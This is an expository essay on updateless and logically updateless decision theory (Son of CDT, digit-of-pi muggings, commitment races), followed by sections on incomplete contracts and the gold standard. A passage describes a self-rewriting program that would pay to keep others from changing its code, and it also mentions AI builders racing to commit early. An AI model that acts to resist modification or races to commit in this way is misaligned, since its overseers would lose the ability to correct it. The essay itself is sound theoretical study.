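Decision theorists describe an agent in the last column as "born into" the problem. The phrase covers both a newly built agent whose first observation is Omega asking for money and a person who had never thought about commitments until Omega finished its explanation. Such an agent might pay because she cares, for its own sake, about the world in which the coin came up heads. *Disentangling four motivations* notes that this can work if she gives enough credence to a world where she was born into the other branch. It also notes that this does not work for an orthodox CDT agent, since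 her payment would not cause anything in the heads world.

An agent created after a problem has begun can also keep a fault that an earlier commitment would have removed. In the Evidential Blackmail problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a stock-trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then decides whether to send the program a letter asking for $100 million. She sends it if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the program will pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this.

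Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove there is no scandal, so EDT recommends losing $100 million to avoid the news of losing $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, since the payment cannot affect the scandal. An EDT program that rewrote itself before any letter came would also refuse, because a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, compared with 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000 for a policy of refusing. But if the program makes its general commitment after opening the letter, it commits to paying.

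### How much the gap matters

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that anyone with an agent's original source code can place the agent in a problem that began in its past. In its example, Retro Blackmail, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy trading program's original code and a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Only a $100 million payment from the program would stop the virus. The researcher will release it only if she is confident that the program will pay. The program has a chance to rewrite itself after she obtains the code but before she decides whether to release the virus.

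A program that would use this chance to become a refuser is safe from the virus, because the researcher could predict this from its original code. A CDT program does not use the chance, because it reasons that the researcher is studying a separate instance of it, whose behaviour it cannot affect. If that instance stays willing to pay, the virus will come anyway, and it is better to lose $100 million than $150 million. The program might even spend $49 million to stop someone from making it a refuser. A version of CDT that selects whole policies also pays in this case, because it too does not count the researcher's model among the things its choice affects.

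This is the basis for the claim that a CDT agent can never repair itself by its own standards. The program understands the situation and has complete control over its code, yet it chooses to remain a target. Thinking harder would not help, because the program would judge any proposed repair by the same causal standard.

Schmied doesn't dispute the reasoning, but he thinks it hardly matters in practice. Humans, and probably almost all agents, face "basically no Son-of-CDT issue", because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. A predictor would have had to tell someone who was going to make the great commitment from someone who was going to adopt FDT outright, and Schmied finds that hard to imagine because the two are so similar.

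The full rewrite can do better on average than the partial one even if an early prediction is only slightly sensitive to which one the agent chooses. Let d be the amount by which choosing the full rewrite instead of the partial one raises the chance that an early predictor expected the agent to one-box or pay. In Newcomb's problem, the full rewrite does better on average if d × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so d must exceed 0.1 percentage points. In the mugging with an early prediction, 0.5 × d × $10,000 must be more than $50, so d must exceed one percentage point.

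Those thresholds are low, but a predictor cannot meet them just by being accurate about a person in general. Someone's old schoolteacher might predict very well whether she keeps her promises, but he would have made the same prediction whichever kind of commitment she made twenty years later, so for him d is zero. Schmied seems right about people on this point, since it is hard to think of anyone whose judgement of a person years ago depended on how she would one day resolve a question in decision theory.

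If he is right, the claim that a CDT agent can never repair herself also needs qualifying. The exception in the partial rewrite is worth $1,000 to her only if she meets a Newcomb box that Omega filled on the basis of an early scan. If she thinks the chance of that is one in a million, the exception is worth a tenth of a cent. She might well choose the full rewrite because it is simpler to write, unless she also fears something like Retro Blackmail, where the exception looks far more valuable.

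Schmied's argument is less convincing when he extends it to almost all agents. A program's original code can stay on a server for years, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Someone with the code could run it to see which rewrite the program chooses, which would bring d close to 1. A designer who worries about this would have to give the program a different decision theory from the start, rather than rely on it to fix the problem later.

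Demski's point about the mugging, that the agent might be the predictor's simulation, gives a CDT agent another reason to choose the full rewrite. Suppose there is a probability s that she is a model Omega is running at 6 a.m. If she is the model, choosing the full rewrite would cause Omega to fill the box. If she cares about the real agent's winnings, the full rewrite is worth choosing when s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, or s is above about 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps she should identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate her.

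*Disentangling four motivations* warns that the details of the simulation could spoil this. Omega might use a coarse model that behaves differently from the real agent. It might also predict an agent who wants paperclips by simulating an otherwise identical one who wants staplers, and then neither agent would have a reason to help the other.

One reader of Schmied's post thinks the limit is partly a good thing, because people whose commitment covers only what they learn later never have to try to control whether they exist. Suppose a woman's grandfather had children only because a reliable predictor told him that his grandchildren would turn down a certain $1,000. A UDT agent whose prior leaves her own existence open might turn the money down. Someone who made a general commitment as an adult already knew that she existed, so she can take it. The reader also thinks that the commitment does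 not go far enough in many other ways and lacks theoretical elegance. Son of CDT is certainly odd in that an agent who rewrote herself at 5 a.m. would take only one box in the 6 a.m. version of Newcomb's problem, while one who did so at 7 a.m. with the same values and the same theory would take both.

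## A mugging that turns on a digit of pi

Someone who makes a general commitment at 7 a.m. can go on caring about how a coin might have landed, as long as she did not know the result then. It is less clear what she should do about results she could work out for herself. In 2009 Nesov replaced the coin in his mugging with a mathematical fact. Omega finds that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks her for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid her $10,000, provided that she would have handed over the $100 for an even one.

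A coin could have landed the other way, but it was mathematically impossible for that digit to be odd. Still, until she calculates it, she is in much the same position as someone waiting for a coin toss. Because she hasn't done the reasoning, she is unsure of something that already follows from what she knows. This is called logical uncertainty. Yuan (2016) introduces the idea in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines that digit, but knowing the definition isn't enough to know the digit.

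Standard probability theory has no room for this. If the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, so does everything that follows from them, and the digit's parity has probability 1 or 0. A probability of one half can only be the estimate of a reasoner with limited time. If p is her probability that the digit is odd when she commits, a policy of paying for an even digit is worth

> p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100.

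| When she commits | p | Value of paying if asked | Value of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before calculating the digit | 1/2 | $4,950 | $0 |
| After finding that it is even | 0 | −$100 | $0 |
| After finding that it is odd | 1 | $10,000 | $0 |

An agent who commits before calculating the digit has the same expected payoff as with the coin. One who calculates first will never hand over any money. If the digit is even, she won't commit, and if it is odd, she is willing to commit because Omega will never ask her to pay. Once she has found that the digit is even, she can't say that she would have been paid in some other possible world, because the digit is even in every possible world.

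### What would she have done if 8 were odd?

The puzzle seems to have a loophole. Suppose she resolves to calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If Omega predicts her simply by running a copy of her, then whenever the digit is odd, the copy finds this out and pays, and Omega rewards her. Whenever the digit is even, she keeps her $100. Before she calculates the digit, this policy has an expected value of $5,000, $50 more than paying when the digit is even.

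Nesov closes the loophole by specifying what Omega predicts. If the agent is a program, Omega finds the part that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces it with the answer "no", and runs the altered program. A program that pays only when the digit is odd will refuse in this run, so it gets nothing.

Dai asked whether Omega could do the same with "0 is odd". He argued that the question of what someone would do if 1 were even has no objective answer, so the result depends on how Omega makes the alteration. Nesov replied that a distant digit is fairly easy to alter because everything she believes about it comes from one procedure, whereas the parity of 1 affects almost everything else she knows. Dai suggested a cleaner version in which Omega works out what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer and involves a false report instead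 of an impossible world.

Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed another way to define the missing answer. In logic a false statement implies every statement, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, she pays" and "if it is even, she refuses". Omega could use whichever proof is shorter. But some digits might have very short proofs, and then an agent could lose the reward through no fault in how she chooses.

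*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises a similar objection using logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims by having many small programs, or "traders", bet on them. In one inductor, most of the successful traders calculate pi in obvious ways, and Omega's alteration changes their answers. In another, they use disguised methods that Omega misses. Suppose the real digit is odd, and an agent using either inductor pays only when it believes the digit is odd. After the alteration, the first agent believes the digit is even and refuses, while the second still believes it is odd and pays. Only the second earns the reward, although the two differ only in how they do their arithmetic. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, and that it has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds. That criticism seems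 right for the version in which Omega edits programs, but it is weaker against Dai's version with a false report.

### A weak agent chooses a program for a strong one

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a version of the problem in which the early agent's choice is clear. A program cannot calculate the digit but has to write a successor that can. The successor will meet Omega, and its winnings go to the original program. The original only has to decide whether the successor pays. That choice amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so a program that thinks the two equally likely should accept. If the digit is even, the successor will then have to give Omega $100, even though the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

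Making the successor ignore the digit altogether would be a mistake. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a record of discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2013, contrasts the mugging with a straight bet, in which someone offers the agent $100 at even odds on the digit's parity and lets it choose a side. An agent that kept its old probabilities would have to guess, with an expected gain of zero, whereas one that calculated the digit would win $100. The workshop's solution uses Dai's UDT2 proposal, in which the early agent chooses the next program to run instead of the next act. While it still thinks the odds are even, the early agent picks a program that pays Omega in the mugging and, for the bet, one that calculates the digit before choosing a side.

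In November 2016 Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, argued that this kind of choice is the same as Son of X. He had found Son of X unsatisfying because one can tell little from the name about how the resulting agent behaves, and because anyone with a good reason to like that agent would presumably have given it its own name.

Garrabrant's argument starts from UDT, in which an agent chooses a policy without using her observations. Even if nobody tells her the digit, she might calculate it while working out which policy is best. She also cannot ignore every computation, because choosing a policy is itself a computation. Garrabrant therefore strictly limits the part of her that chooses, for example to one second of computing time. She treats whatever she cannot work out in that second as something she will observe later. Her policy can respond to what she observes,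 but the observation does not influence which policy she picks.

The policy is then a table that gives an act for each possible result of the harder calculations. A program can do the same job by carrying out the calculations and performing the act listed for the result. Conversely, any program counts as a policy if one treats its output as the observation and adds the rule "do whatever the output is". Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing a program. A logically updateless agent is one that follows the program a severely limited agent chose for it.

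Any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself chooses, while it is still weak, what its stronger self will run. It judges the options without the results that only the stronger self can obtain. This process produces Son of X, and it is also the one the previous paragraph described. The result depends on how the weak agent ranks the programs. Ranking them by CDT produces Son of CDT, with its exception for early predictions, and ranking them by EDT produces Son of EDT. Garrabrant claims that each theory has its own logically updateless version, which is its Son.

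The argument explains what logical updatelessness is, but achieving it is still hard. According to *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), coins are easier than digits because the earlier agent can fill in the whole table herself, and her later self only has to look up the entry. With mathematical facts, the later self is also the better reasoner, so the earlier self has to hand control to a program she does not fully understand and still get it to serve her ends, much as a person might try to direct a more capable AI.

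### How long to think first

Dai agreed that this was the obvious next step for UDT and said he had proposed something similar in 2011. His difficulty was that someone has to limit how long the early agent thinks before it chooses, and both too little and too much thinking can lead to bad outcomes.

An agent that thinks too little before committing may have badly wrong probabilities. In the digit mugging, even a large error may not change the decision, because paying is the better policy as long as p is above about 1%. If Omega offered only $110, p would have to exceed 48%, and a small error could reverse the decision. A mugger could also exploit the agent by demanding $100 if 3¹⁰⁰⁰ is odd and promising $10,000 if it is even. An agent that committed before noticing that every power of 3 is odd would pay him every time. Nesov's Omega does not do this, because it decides to play the game without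 regard to the answer, but a weak agent may not be able to tell the two kinds of mugger apart.

An agent that thinks too much becomes the agent who has calculated the digit and refuses to pay. Dai was more concerned about what such an agent would lose in bargaining. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* illustrates this with two machines, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. A digit of pi determines which of them gets control of the universe. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of its own product, or hand control to the loser, who would make 10²⁰ of the other. Before either machine knows the digit, each expects ½ × 10²⁰ of its own product if they agree that the winner will hand over control, and ½ × 10¹⁰ if they don't. A machine that has already calculated that it is the winner expects only to lose from the agreement.

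Nesov first answered that the winner should keep everything, because both machines can calculate the digit and so neither has any reason to plan for the other result. Dai then asked what a machine should do if it had the chance to rewrite itself before it could calculate the digit. Nesov changed his mind, changed it back, and finally said that Dai had convinced him he was confused. Dai replied that he was similarly confused.

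If several groups are building AI systems, the same reasoning gives each group a motive to cut its early agent's thinking time below what would otherwise be best. Its system could then commit sooner, before learning about the other systems' commitments, in the hope that they would learn of its commitment and adapt to it. *The Commitment Races problem* treats this as one example of a wider danger.

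Garrabrant did not claim to have an answer. He planned to leave the thinking time, meaning the stage at which a logical inductor hands over control, as an adjustable setting. He hoped to prove that an agent does well if the setting is high enough and its problems are far enough beyond what it could work out by then. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* develops the approach by having an early inductor choose the policy for a later one. This helps because the early inductor may not yet have ruled out links between its choice and a prediction, as a better-informed inductor would have.

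*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a more specific rule, that an agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed before choosing a policy. In its example, Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if it were 0. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. Suppose this second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent who always pays expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. An agent who looks and is willing to pay only if the second bit is 1 expects 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents.

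Looking helps because Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines the hidden one being different. If Omega changed both bits together, the agent would do better to choose her policy before looking. So she needs to stay ignorant only of the facts that the predictor varies, not to avoid thinking in general. This is an improvement on a single time limit, but she has to know which facts those are, and an agent preparing for predictors and rivals she has never imagined does not know.

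### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this was a reason to worry about building an agent that follows X. He asked why, if we trust X's decisions, we shouldn't also trust its decision to replace itself with Son of X. If we don't trust its decisions, he argued, we are in trouble anyway. He agreed that Son of X is unsatisfying to think about, but suggested thinking about X instead and treating its rewriting of itself as one more decision it makes. He granted that starting with a worse decision theory, or with an agent that already knows too much mathematics, would have some downside, but he considered other problems in AI safety far more pressing.

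This is a good answer to Garrabrant's complaint that Son of X is opaque, but a weaker answer to Dai. A decision to replace oneself can be very hard to reverse, and the race gives builders a reason to have X make it after very little thought. One might trust X to decide after a year of thought but not after a second. X's approval of a successor also doesn't show that the successor is a good one, since the CDT trading program facing Retro Blackmail approved of remaining a target. Christiano can say that such cases fall under the second half of his dilemma, because they are reasons not to trust X in the first place, but then someone has to say which agents deserve that trust.

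Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, try to do this mathematically. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They prove that UDT1.1, the version that selects a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy in which it rewrites itself, if payoffs depend only on how an agent behaves. For every policy that includes a rewrite, another produces the same behaviour without one, and under that assumption the two are worth the same.

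Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with the result, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust, whereas a realistic agent has to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict. They turn to Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time. That version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then presses again. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. Their first theorem for this version assumes that such traps don't occur, and they say this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Christiano takes that kind of trust for granted in his first question.

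### Facts she has always known

All of these proposals start from a time when the agent did not know the digit. Suppose instead that she memorised 10,000 digits of pi as a child and first hears of such offers when Omega asks for her $100. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* concludes that there might be no compelling justification for ignoring mathematical facts one knows from the start.

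*Disentangling four motivations* reaches this view by checking each reason for paying. A general commitment covers only what she learns after making it. Someone who cares about worlds other than her own might pay over a coin, but the paper finds it nonsensical to care about a world that could not exist. The possibility that she is Omega's simulation is a little more promising, because a simulator might fool her about the digit, though perhaps not about every mathematical fact. There may also be real worlds where Omega offers the same game with odd and even swapped, and where a reward is linked to her willingness to pay here. That would give her an ordinary reason to pay, but the reason does not apply to facts that nobody picked for a bet.

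Nesov suggested a less direct route in a comment on that post. One agent knows that a digit is odd, a second "knows" that it is even, and a third has no idea. The first has no reason to deal with the second, who cannot exist. But the third has to take both of them seriously, and the first may have reason to deal with the third. The first agent can therefore end up giving some weight to the impossible agent's interests. This seems to move the problem more than solve it, since someone who denies owing anything to her own earlier, ignorant self is unlikely to feel bound by a hypothetical ignorant agent.

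A reader of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) would rather give up logical updatelessness, and proposed that agents ignore what they observe when they choose a policy but use everything they calculate. Such an agent never has a motive to avoid thinking. It does badly in muggings over digits of pi, but this reader expects these to be rare, and an agent that saw one coming could build another agent to handle it.

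Soto had two main objections. The first, which he took from the philosopher W. V. Quine, was that there is no sharp line between calculating and observing. Someone who reads the digit off a calculator seems to be doing both. The reader did not think this mattered, since a designer can specify which inputs come from outside and count everything the agent does internally as calculation. Soto's second objection was that rivals might not follow the same rule, and could gain an advantage by committing before they had worked out certain facts. He doubted that building another agent would help, because the first agent would have to decide what to build before it had thought much about anything.

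In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. His reason was much the same as Demski's in the case of the two sandwiches. Soto agreed, but pointed out that an agent's past self still has to decide which later acts should depend on which later discoveries, and that different priors will give different answers. The reader accepted that his rule gives up some potential value. An agent who followed it would pay Omega when the game depended on a coin, but refuse when it depended on a digit of pi that she had already worked out. If she heard about the digit game before calculating the digit, she could still sign Nesov's contract.

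## Contracts and public rules that cannot name every event

Two firms that sign a long contract face much the same difficulty as a person who commits herself in advance. They want to fix now what each will do later, but they cannot list everything that might happen. Economists call a contract incomplete if it omits or is vague about events that matter to the parties. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that buys its coal from a particular mine.

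Suppose a museum wants a workshop to build a display case for the best object its archaeologists dig up next summer. That might be a scrap of cloth or a ship's timbers, so nobody can describe the right case today. The right case will be worth $100,000 to the museum, and any other will be worthless. Building the right one will cost the workshop either $20,000 or $60,000. If the workshop spends $15,000 on machinery now, the chance of the lower cost rises from 25% to 75%, which reduces the average building cost by $20,000.

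The machinery is worth buying, but the workshop won't buy it without a contract. Suppose the museum can always bargain the price down to the workshop's production cost. Any saving from the machinery then goes to the museum through a lower price, and the workshop never recovers the $15,000 it spent. Both would gain if the museum could commit to a higher price, but they cannot yet specify what it would be buying.

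### Agreeing on payoffs instead of events

Many economists attributed the incompleteness of contracts to this kind of difficulty. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Maskin and Tirole argue that it need not make the parties worse off. If the parties can foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

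The simplest version solves the museum's problem, and they give it in a footnote. After the dig, the workshop describes a case. The museum either accepts it and pays $100,000 or rejects it and pays nothing. (The price should be a dollar lower, so the museum prefers to accept.) The workshop has no reason to describe the wrong case, because the museum would reject it. It also keeps whatever it saves on costs, so it buys the machinery and expects to make $100,000 − $30,000 − $15,000 = $55,000.

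The museum now gains nothing from the trade itself, whereas without a contract it would have expected to gain $50,000. The workshop can compensate the museum by paying it $52,000 on signing. The museum is then $2,000 better off than without a contract, and the workshop is $3,000 better off.

This works neatly because the price doesn't depend on anything that only the parties know. In general, the right terms depend on values and costs that both parties learn but no court can check. For such cases, Maskin and Tirole propose a contract that refers to designs by number. Instead of "a steel frame", it specifies "design 3, worth $100,000 to the museum and costing the workshop $20,000", and what the parties should do if those turn out to be the payoffs. Once the object is out of the ground, someone has to match the numbers to real designs and report the payoffs truthfully.

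They use large fines to get truthful reports. If the workshop reports first and the fine is $1 million, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The workshop announces which designs are possible, what each is worth to the museum and costs the workshop, and which number each one has.
2. If the museum accepts the report, the parties do what the contract lists for those payoffs. If it challenges the report, the workshop pays it $1 million.
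3. The museum may object that the workshop left out a possible design or listed an impossible one. A court can check this, and no trade takes place.
4. It may object that the workshop misreported its own costs. It then offers the workshop a choice that a truthful workshop and a lying one would answer differently. If the answer bears the workshop out, the museum has to pay $2 million to a third party.
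5. It may object that the workshop misreported the museum's values. It then hands the $1 million to a third party and gives its own figures, which the workshop can test in the same way.

Suppose the museum and the workshop had agreed on a price halfway between the museum's value and the workshop's cost. A workshop with a cost of $20,000 should receive $60,000, but if it reports a cost of $60,000 it will receive $80,000. The museum can challenge the report by making the workshop choose between building the case for no pay and paying $50,000 to be let off. A workshop whose cost really was $60,000 would pay to be let off, while one whose cost was $20,000 would rather build, which would show that it had lied. The museum keeps the $1 million if its challenge was right and ends up $1 million poorer if it was wrong, so the workshop tells the truth and the museum doesn't challenge it.

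Describing every possible design after the dig could still be a lot of work. Maskin and Tirole therefore add an opening round in which the workshop proposes one design and one price. The museum can accept, or pay a small fee to start the full procedure. Both can predict how the full procedure would end, so the workshop proposes roughly that outcome and the museum accepts it. The workshop and museum only have to describe one design, much as an agent who selects policies only has to work out her policy's entry for the situation she is in.

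### What the result requires

The conditions are demanding:

- Both parties start with the same probabilities for the payoffs and understand how their investments affect them. Both learn the true payoffs afterwards.
- A court can check whether a given design is possible.
- The parties can describe some fallback in advance, such as no trade, that will always be available and that both like less than the outcome they are aiming for.
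- That outcome is efficient, so no alternative would benefit one party without harming the other.
- The parties can commit not to renegotiate.
- The contract is "welfare-neutral": if two events differ only in ways that affect neither party's preferences, both parties do equally well in either event.

The procedure with fines also assumes that the fines have no upper limit and that each party values money independently of the design. The general theorem needs neither assumption, but it does not help agents who cannot foresee even the payoffs.

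Welfare-neutrality is the least obvious condition, and Maskin and Tirole give an example in which it fails. An employee makes a widget that comes out blue if he works hard and red if he shirks. Hard work makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties had foreseen the colours, the employer could have agreed to pay for a blue widget whatever its quality, and the employee would have borne no risk. Without that foresight, his pay has to be based on quality, which depends partly on luck.

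Reports cannot recover the missing information here, because the procedure detects lies by offering people choices, and both parties would make the same choices whether the widget was red or blue. The parties lose nothing from this restriction if two further conditions hold whenever two events affect preferences in the same way. First, the relative value of an extra dollar to the two parties must be the same in both events. Second, knowing which event occurred must give no further evidence about how hard anyone worked. The widget example violates the second condition, but Maskin and Tirole find that virtually all the models in the literature they criticise satisfy both.

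They do not expect firms to use such procedures, and they accept that the costs of foreseeing and describing events matter in practice. They object that economists assumed people were rational enough to calculate the payoffs of every investment, then explained incomplete contracts by saying that the same people could not foresee events. Tirole (1999) describes this as a tension between two assumptions. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, adds that he accepts what the literature had taught economists about ownership and disputes only its foundations. If this objection is right, a better explanation of incomplete contracts would need a theory of people whose reasoning is limited.

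### If the parties can tear it up

The condition on renegotiation matters most for a person committing herself. Suppose the museum and the workshop can replace their contract whenever both agree to. The workshop describes the right case, but the museum rejects it, pays nothing, and then offers to buy the same case at cost. The workshop would gain nothing by refusing, so it agrees. It can foresee this before the dig, so it never buys the machinery.

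The fines would also be less effective, because the museum and the workshop would sign a new contract and share the $2 million rather than pay it to a third party.

Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, analyse a buyer who will want one special good out of many. If the buyer and seller can commit not to renegotiate, they get the best possible result by giving the seller the right to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they cannot, then as the number of goods grows, the best contract they could write becomes worth no more than having no contract. Both results hold whether or not the parties can describe the goods beforehand. Ilya Segal, in work from the same period, also concluded that the best contract can be no contract.

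The number of goods matters because of how their costs compare. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs and the museum again takes all the gains from renegotiating. If the contract leads to the wrong design, the parties switch to the right one, and the museum pays the workshop just enough to agree. The workshop therefore ends up with its original contract payment minus what the wrong design would have cost.

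| | Right design | Cost of design 1 | Cost of design 2 | Cost of design 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-cost summer | Design 1 | $20,000 | $20,040 | $59,960 |
| High-cost summer | Design 1,000 | $20,040 | $20,080 | $60,000 |

Every design costs the workshop $40 less in the first summer, although the design the museum wants costs $40,000 less. Fines cannot widen the gap, because one party now receives whatever the other loses. The contract can therefore leave the workshop at most $40 better off in the low-cost summer, far too little to make it spend $15,000 on machinery. If there were only one possible design, the parties could fix its price in advance, and the workshop would keep the full $40,000.

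Maskin and Tirole question why rational parties should be unable to rule out renegotiation. The parties could register the contract publicly and appoint an arbitrator. They could also add a clause letting whichever party produces evidence of a second contract collect a large penalty from the other, which would give both a reason to reveal one.

They also show that the difficulty disappears in such models if the parties are even slightly averse to risk and there is no limit on what they can pay each other. After a failed challenge, the museum would have to make a large gamble with the workshop instead of paying a stranger. A fair coin toss for $1 million is a severe punishment for someone who fears risk, even though it is worth nothing to someone indifferent to it. The gamble would deter the museum from making false challenges, and the workshop would gain nothing by making a valid one fail.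 This solves the problem within the models, though it is hard to imagine a museum signing such a contract. The two sides do agree that the parties' inability to describe events does not by itself defeat them. Much more depends on whether the parties can hold each other to what they signed.

### A contract with one signature

This gives some support to general-purpose commitments. A person who makes one doesn't have to describe Omega or the driver in the desert in advance, as long as she can reconstruct the payoffs and probabilities later.

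But the hitchhiker has nobody to keep her reports honest. The workshop tells the truth because the museum knows the facts and profits from exposing a lie. At the cash machine, only the hitchhiker judges whether this was the sort of ride she had in mind when she promised to pay, and she can save $1,000 by deciding that it wasn't. She could leave a deposit with a friend and forfeit it if she breaks her word, but the friend would have to find out what happened in the desert and would need a reason to enforce the penalty.

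Her commitment is also easier to cancel than the contract between the museum and the workshop, because she needs only her own consent, and the earlier self who would object is no longer there. The museum and the workshop must both agree to cancel, which is why a clause that rewards informers might stop them. Unless an attachment or some outside device holds her to the commitment, she is in a weaker position than the parties in Hart and Moore's model who cannot stop themselves from renegotiating. An agent who can rewrite how she decides is more like the parties who can rule out renegotiation.

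Once in town, the hitchhiker would lose $1,000 and gain nothing by paying the driver, just as she would by giving $1,000 to a passer-by who asked for it. Her commitment requires her to pay the driver and not the passer-by because of how she got to town. That history no longer affects what she wants, just as the widget's colour doesn't affect what the employer and employee want. She therefore cannot tell what she is committed to from her present preferences. She has to remember the history and judge it as she would have done before the ride.

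### Gold, except in wartime

A government resembles a lone individual more than a firm does, because it can usually change the laws that would bind it. When it wants to borrow for a war, it is in much the same position as the hitchhiker. It benefits if lenders expect full repayment, but once it has spent the money, it can save its taxpayers a great deal by letting inflation erode the value of the debt. Lenders who foresee this will charge more or refuse to lend.

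In *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, Bordo and Kydland (1992) argue that several governments dealt with this problem through the gold standard, under which they promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. On their account, the promise included an exception for major wars. A government could then stop exchanging paper for gold, print money and sell bonds, on the understanding that it would return to gold at the old price after the war and a period of adjustment. The public accepted a similar but more limited exception for banking panics.

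The exception covered wars nobody had foreseen when the rule began, but not every kind of surprise. Bordo and Kydland accept that an ideal rule would list many contingencies. They think a practical one should include only the most important, because a long list is hard to understand and leaves the public unsure whether the government means to keep its word.

| Country | Gold payments suspended | Occasion | Return |
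| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 1797–1821 | Wars with France | Old price |
| France | 1848–50 and 1870–78 | Revolution; war with Prussia | Old price |
| United States | 1862–78 | Civil War | Old price |
| Britain | 1914–25 | First World War | Old price |
| France | From the First World War to 1928 | First World War | Much reduced value |

Britain's first suspension began after a run on the banks, while France was threatening to invade. People expected it to last a few months, but it lasted 24 years. Parliament debated who was to blame for the falling pound, but there was little discussion of giving up the old price until shortly before the return to gold. However, the Bank of England asked for repeated delays after the fighting ended in 1815, and Bordo and Kydland count these as departures from the rule. They concede that it is hard to tell a suspension that the rule allows from an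 abandonment of the rule.

Bond prices provide better evidence, because investors were risking their own money. In the United States after the Civil War, investors accepted lower interest on bonds payable in paper dollars, or "greenbacks", than on bonds payable in gold. That made sense only if they expected greenbacks to rise towards their old value. In most half-years from 1869 to 1878, their forecasts were close to what happened. One of the two clear exceptions came in early 1876, ahead of an election that threatened the return to gold.

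Italy, by contrast, adopted the gold standard in 1865 but dropped it the next year to pay for a war with Austria, and stayed off it until 1883 while the government ran deficits. During those years its long-term bonds paid over two percentage points a year more than French ones, after allowing for changes in the exchange rate. The gap was close to zero while Italy was back on gold, from 1884 to 1894. It then widened to about two points before narrowing to half a point after 1902, when Italy was off gold but behaved as if it were on it. This fits the view that lenders rewarded governments for keeping to the rule, but a government that balances its budget is also a safer borrower for other reasons.

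Britain kept its promise by returning to gold in 1821, and Bordo and Kydland suggest that this may have been one reason lenders were willing to finance a much larger share of its spending during the next suspension. Bond sales paid for 64.4% of British spending in the First World War, compared with 40.5% in the French wars. Money creation paid for 3.8%, compared with 1.5%.

Several things made the exception credible. Anyone could see whether there was a war and whether the government later returned to the old gold price. A government was also unlikely to start a war just to get out of its debts. If it broke the rule, it would pay more to borrow in the next war, and smaller countries feared losing access to lenders in London. Sweden put its gold rule in its constitution, so changing it took two identical votes in parliament with an election in between.

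Politics also affected whether countries returned to the old price, because returning meant years of falling prices, which hurt farmers and debtors. Bordo and Kydland point out that few of them could vote in Britain in 1821. In the United States, where more of them could, the act that restored gold passed Congress by one vote. The rule did not last long under the pressures after 1914. France returned to gold in 1928 at a much lower value, and in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt devalued the dollar to raise prices, without a war to justify it.

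Hart and Moore's *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004) treats a contract as a list of outcomes in which the parties rule out everything not on the list and choose from the list later. The gold standard similarly ruled out a permanent change in the price of gold but left wartime policy open. A person can commit herself in the same way, for example by resolving to keep every commitment unless keeping it would kill her. Schmied's reader who would forgo some money for his past self, but would not burn to death for him, had in effect made this kind of exception. It does little damage as long as he settles it beforehand and cannot easily convince himself that it applies when it doesn't.

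The drawback of that clarity is that an unforeseen event does not justify departing from the rule. Bordo and Kydland treat any deliberate departure as a breach, "under whatever guise", even if the excuse is a disaster that the rule left out. The general-purpose commitment was meant to handle such events. It should give better answers when a person applies it honestly, but it is far harder for anyone else to check whether she has.

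She also lacks the government's main reason to keep its word. Britain could expect to fight and borrow again, and its lenders would remember what it had done in 1821. Nesov's Omega makes its offer only once, so someone who has just lost the toss has no future dealings with Omega that paying the $100 would protect.

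## A game of Chicken against an opponent nobody had imagined

A government on the gold standard had to decide in advance which emergencies would excuse it from paying. An agent who selects policies needs no such list, but her prior may also leave out an emergency. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what she should do if she discovers the omission only after committing.

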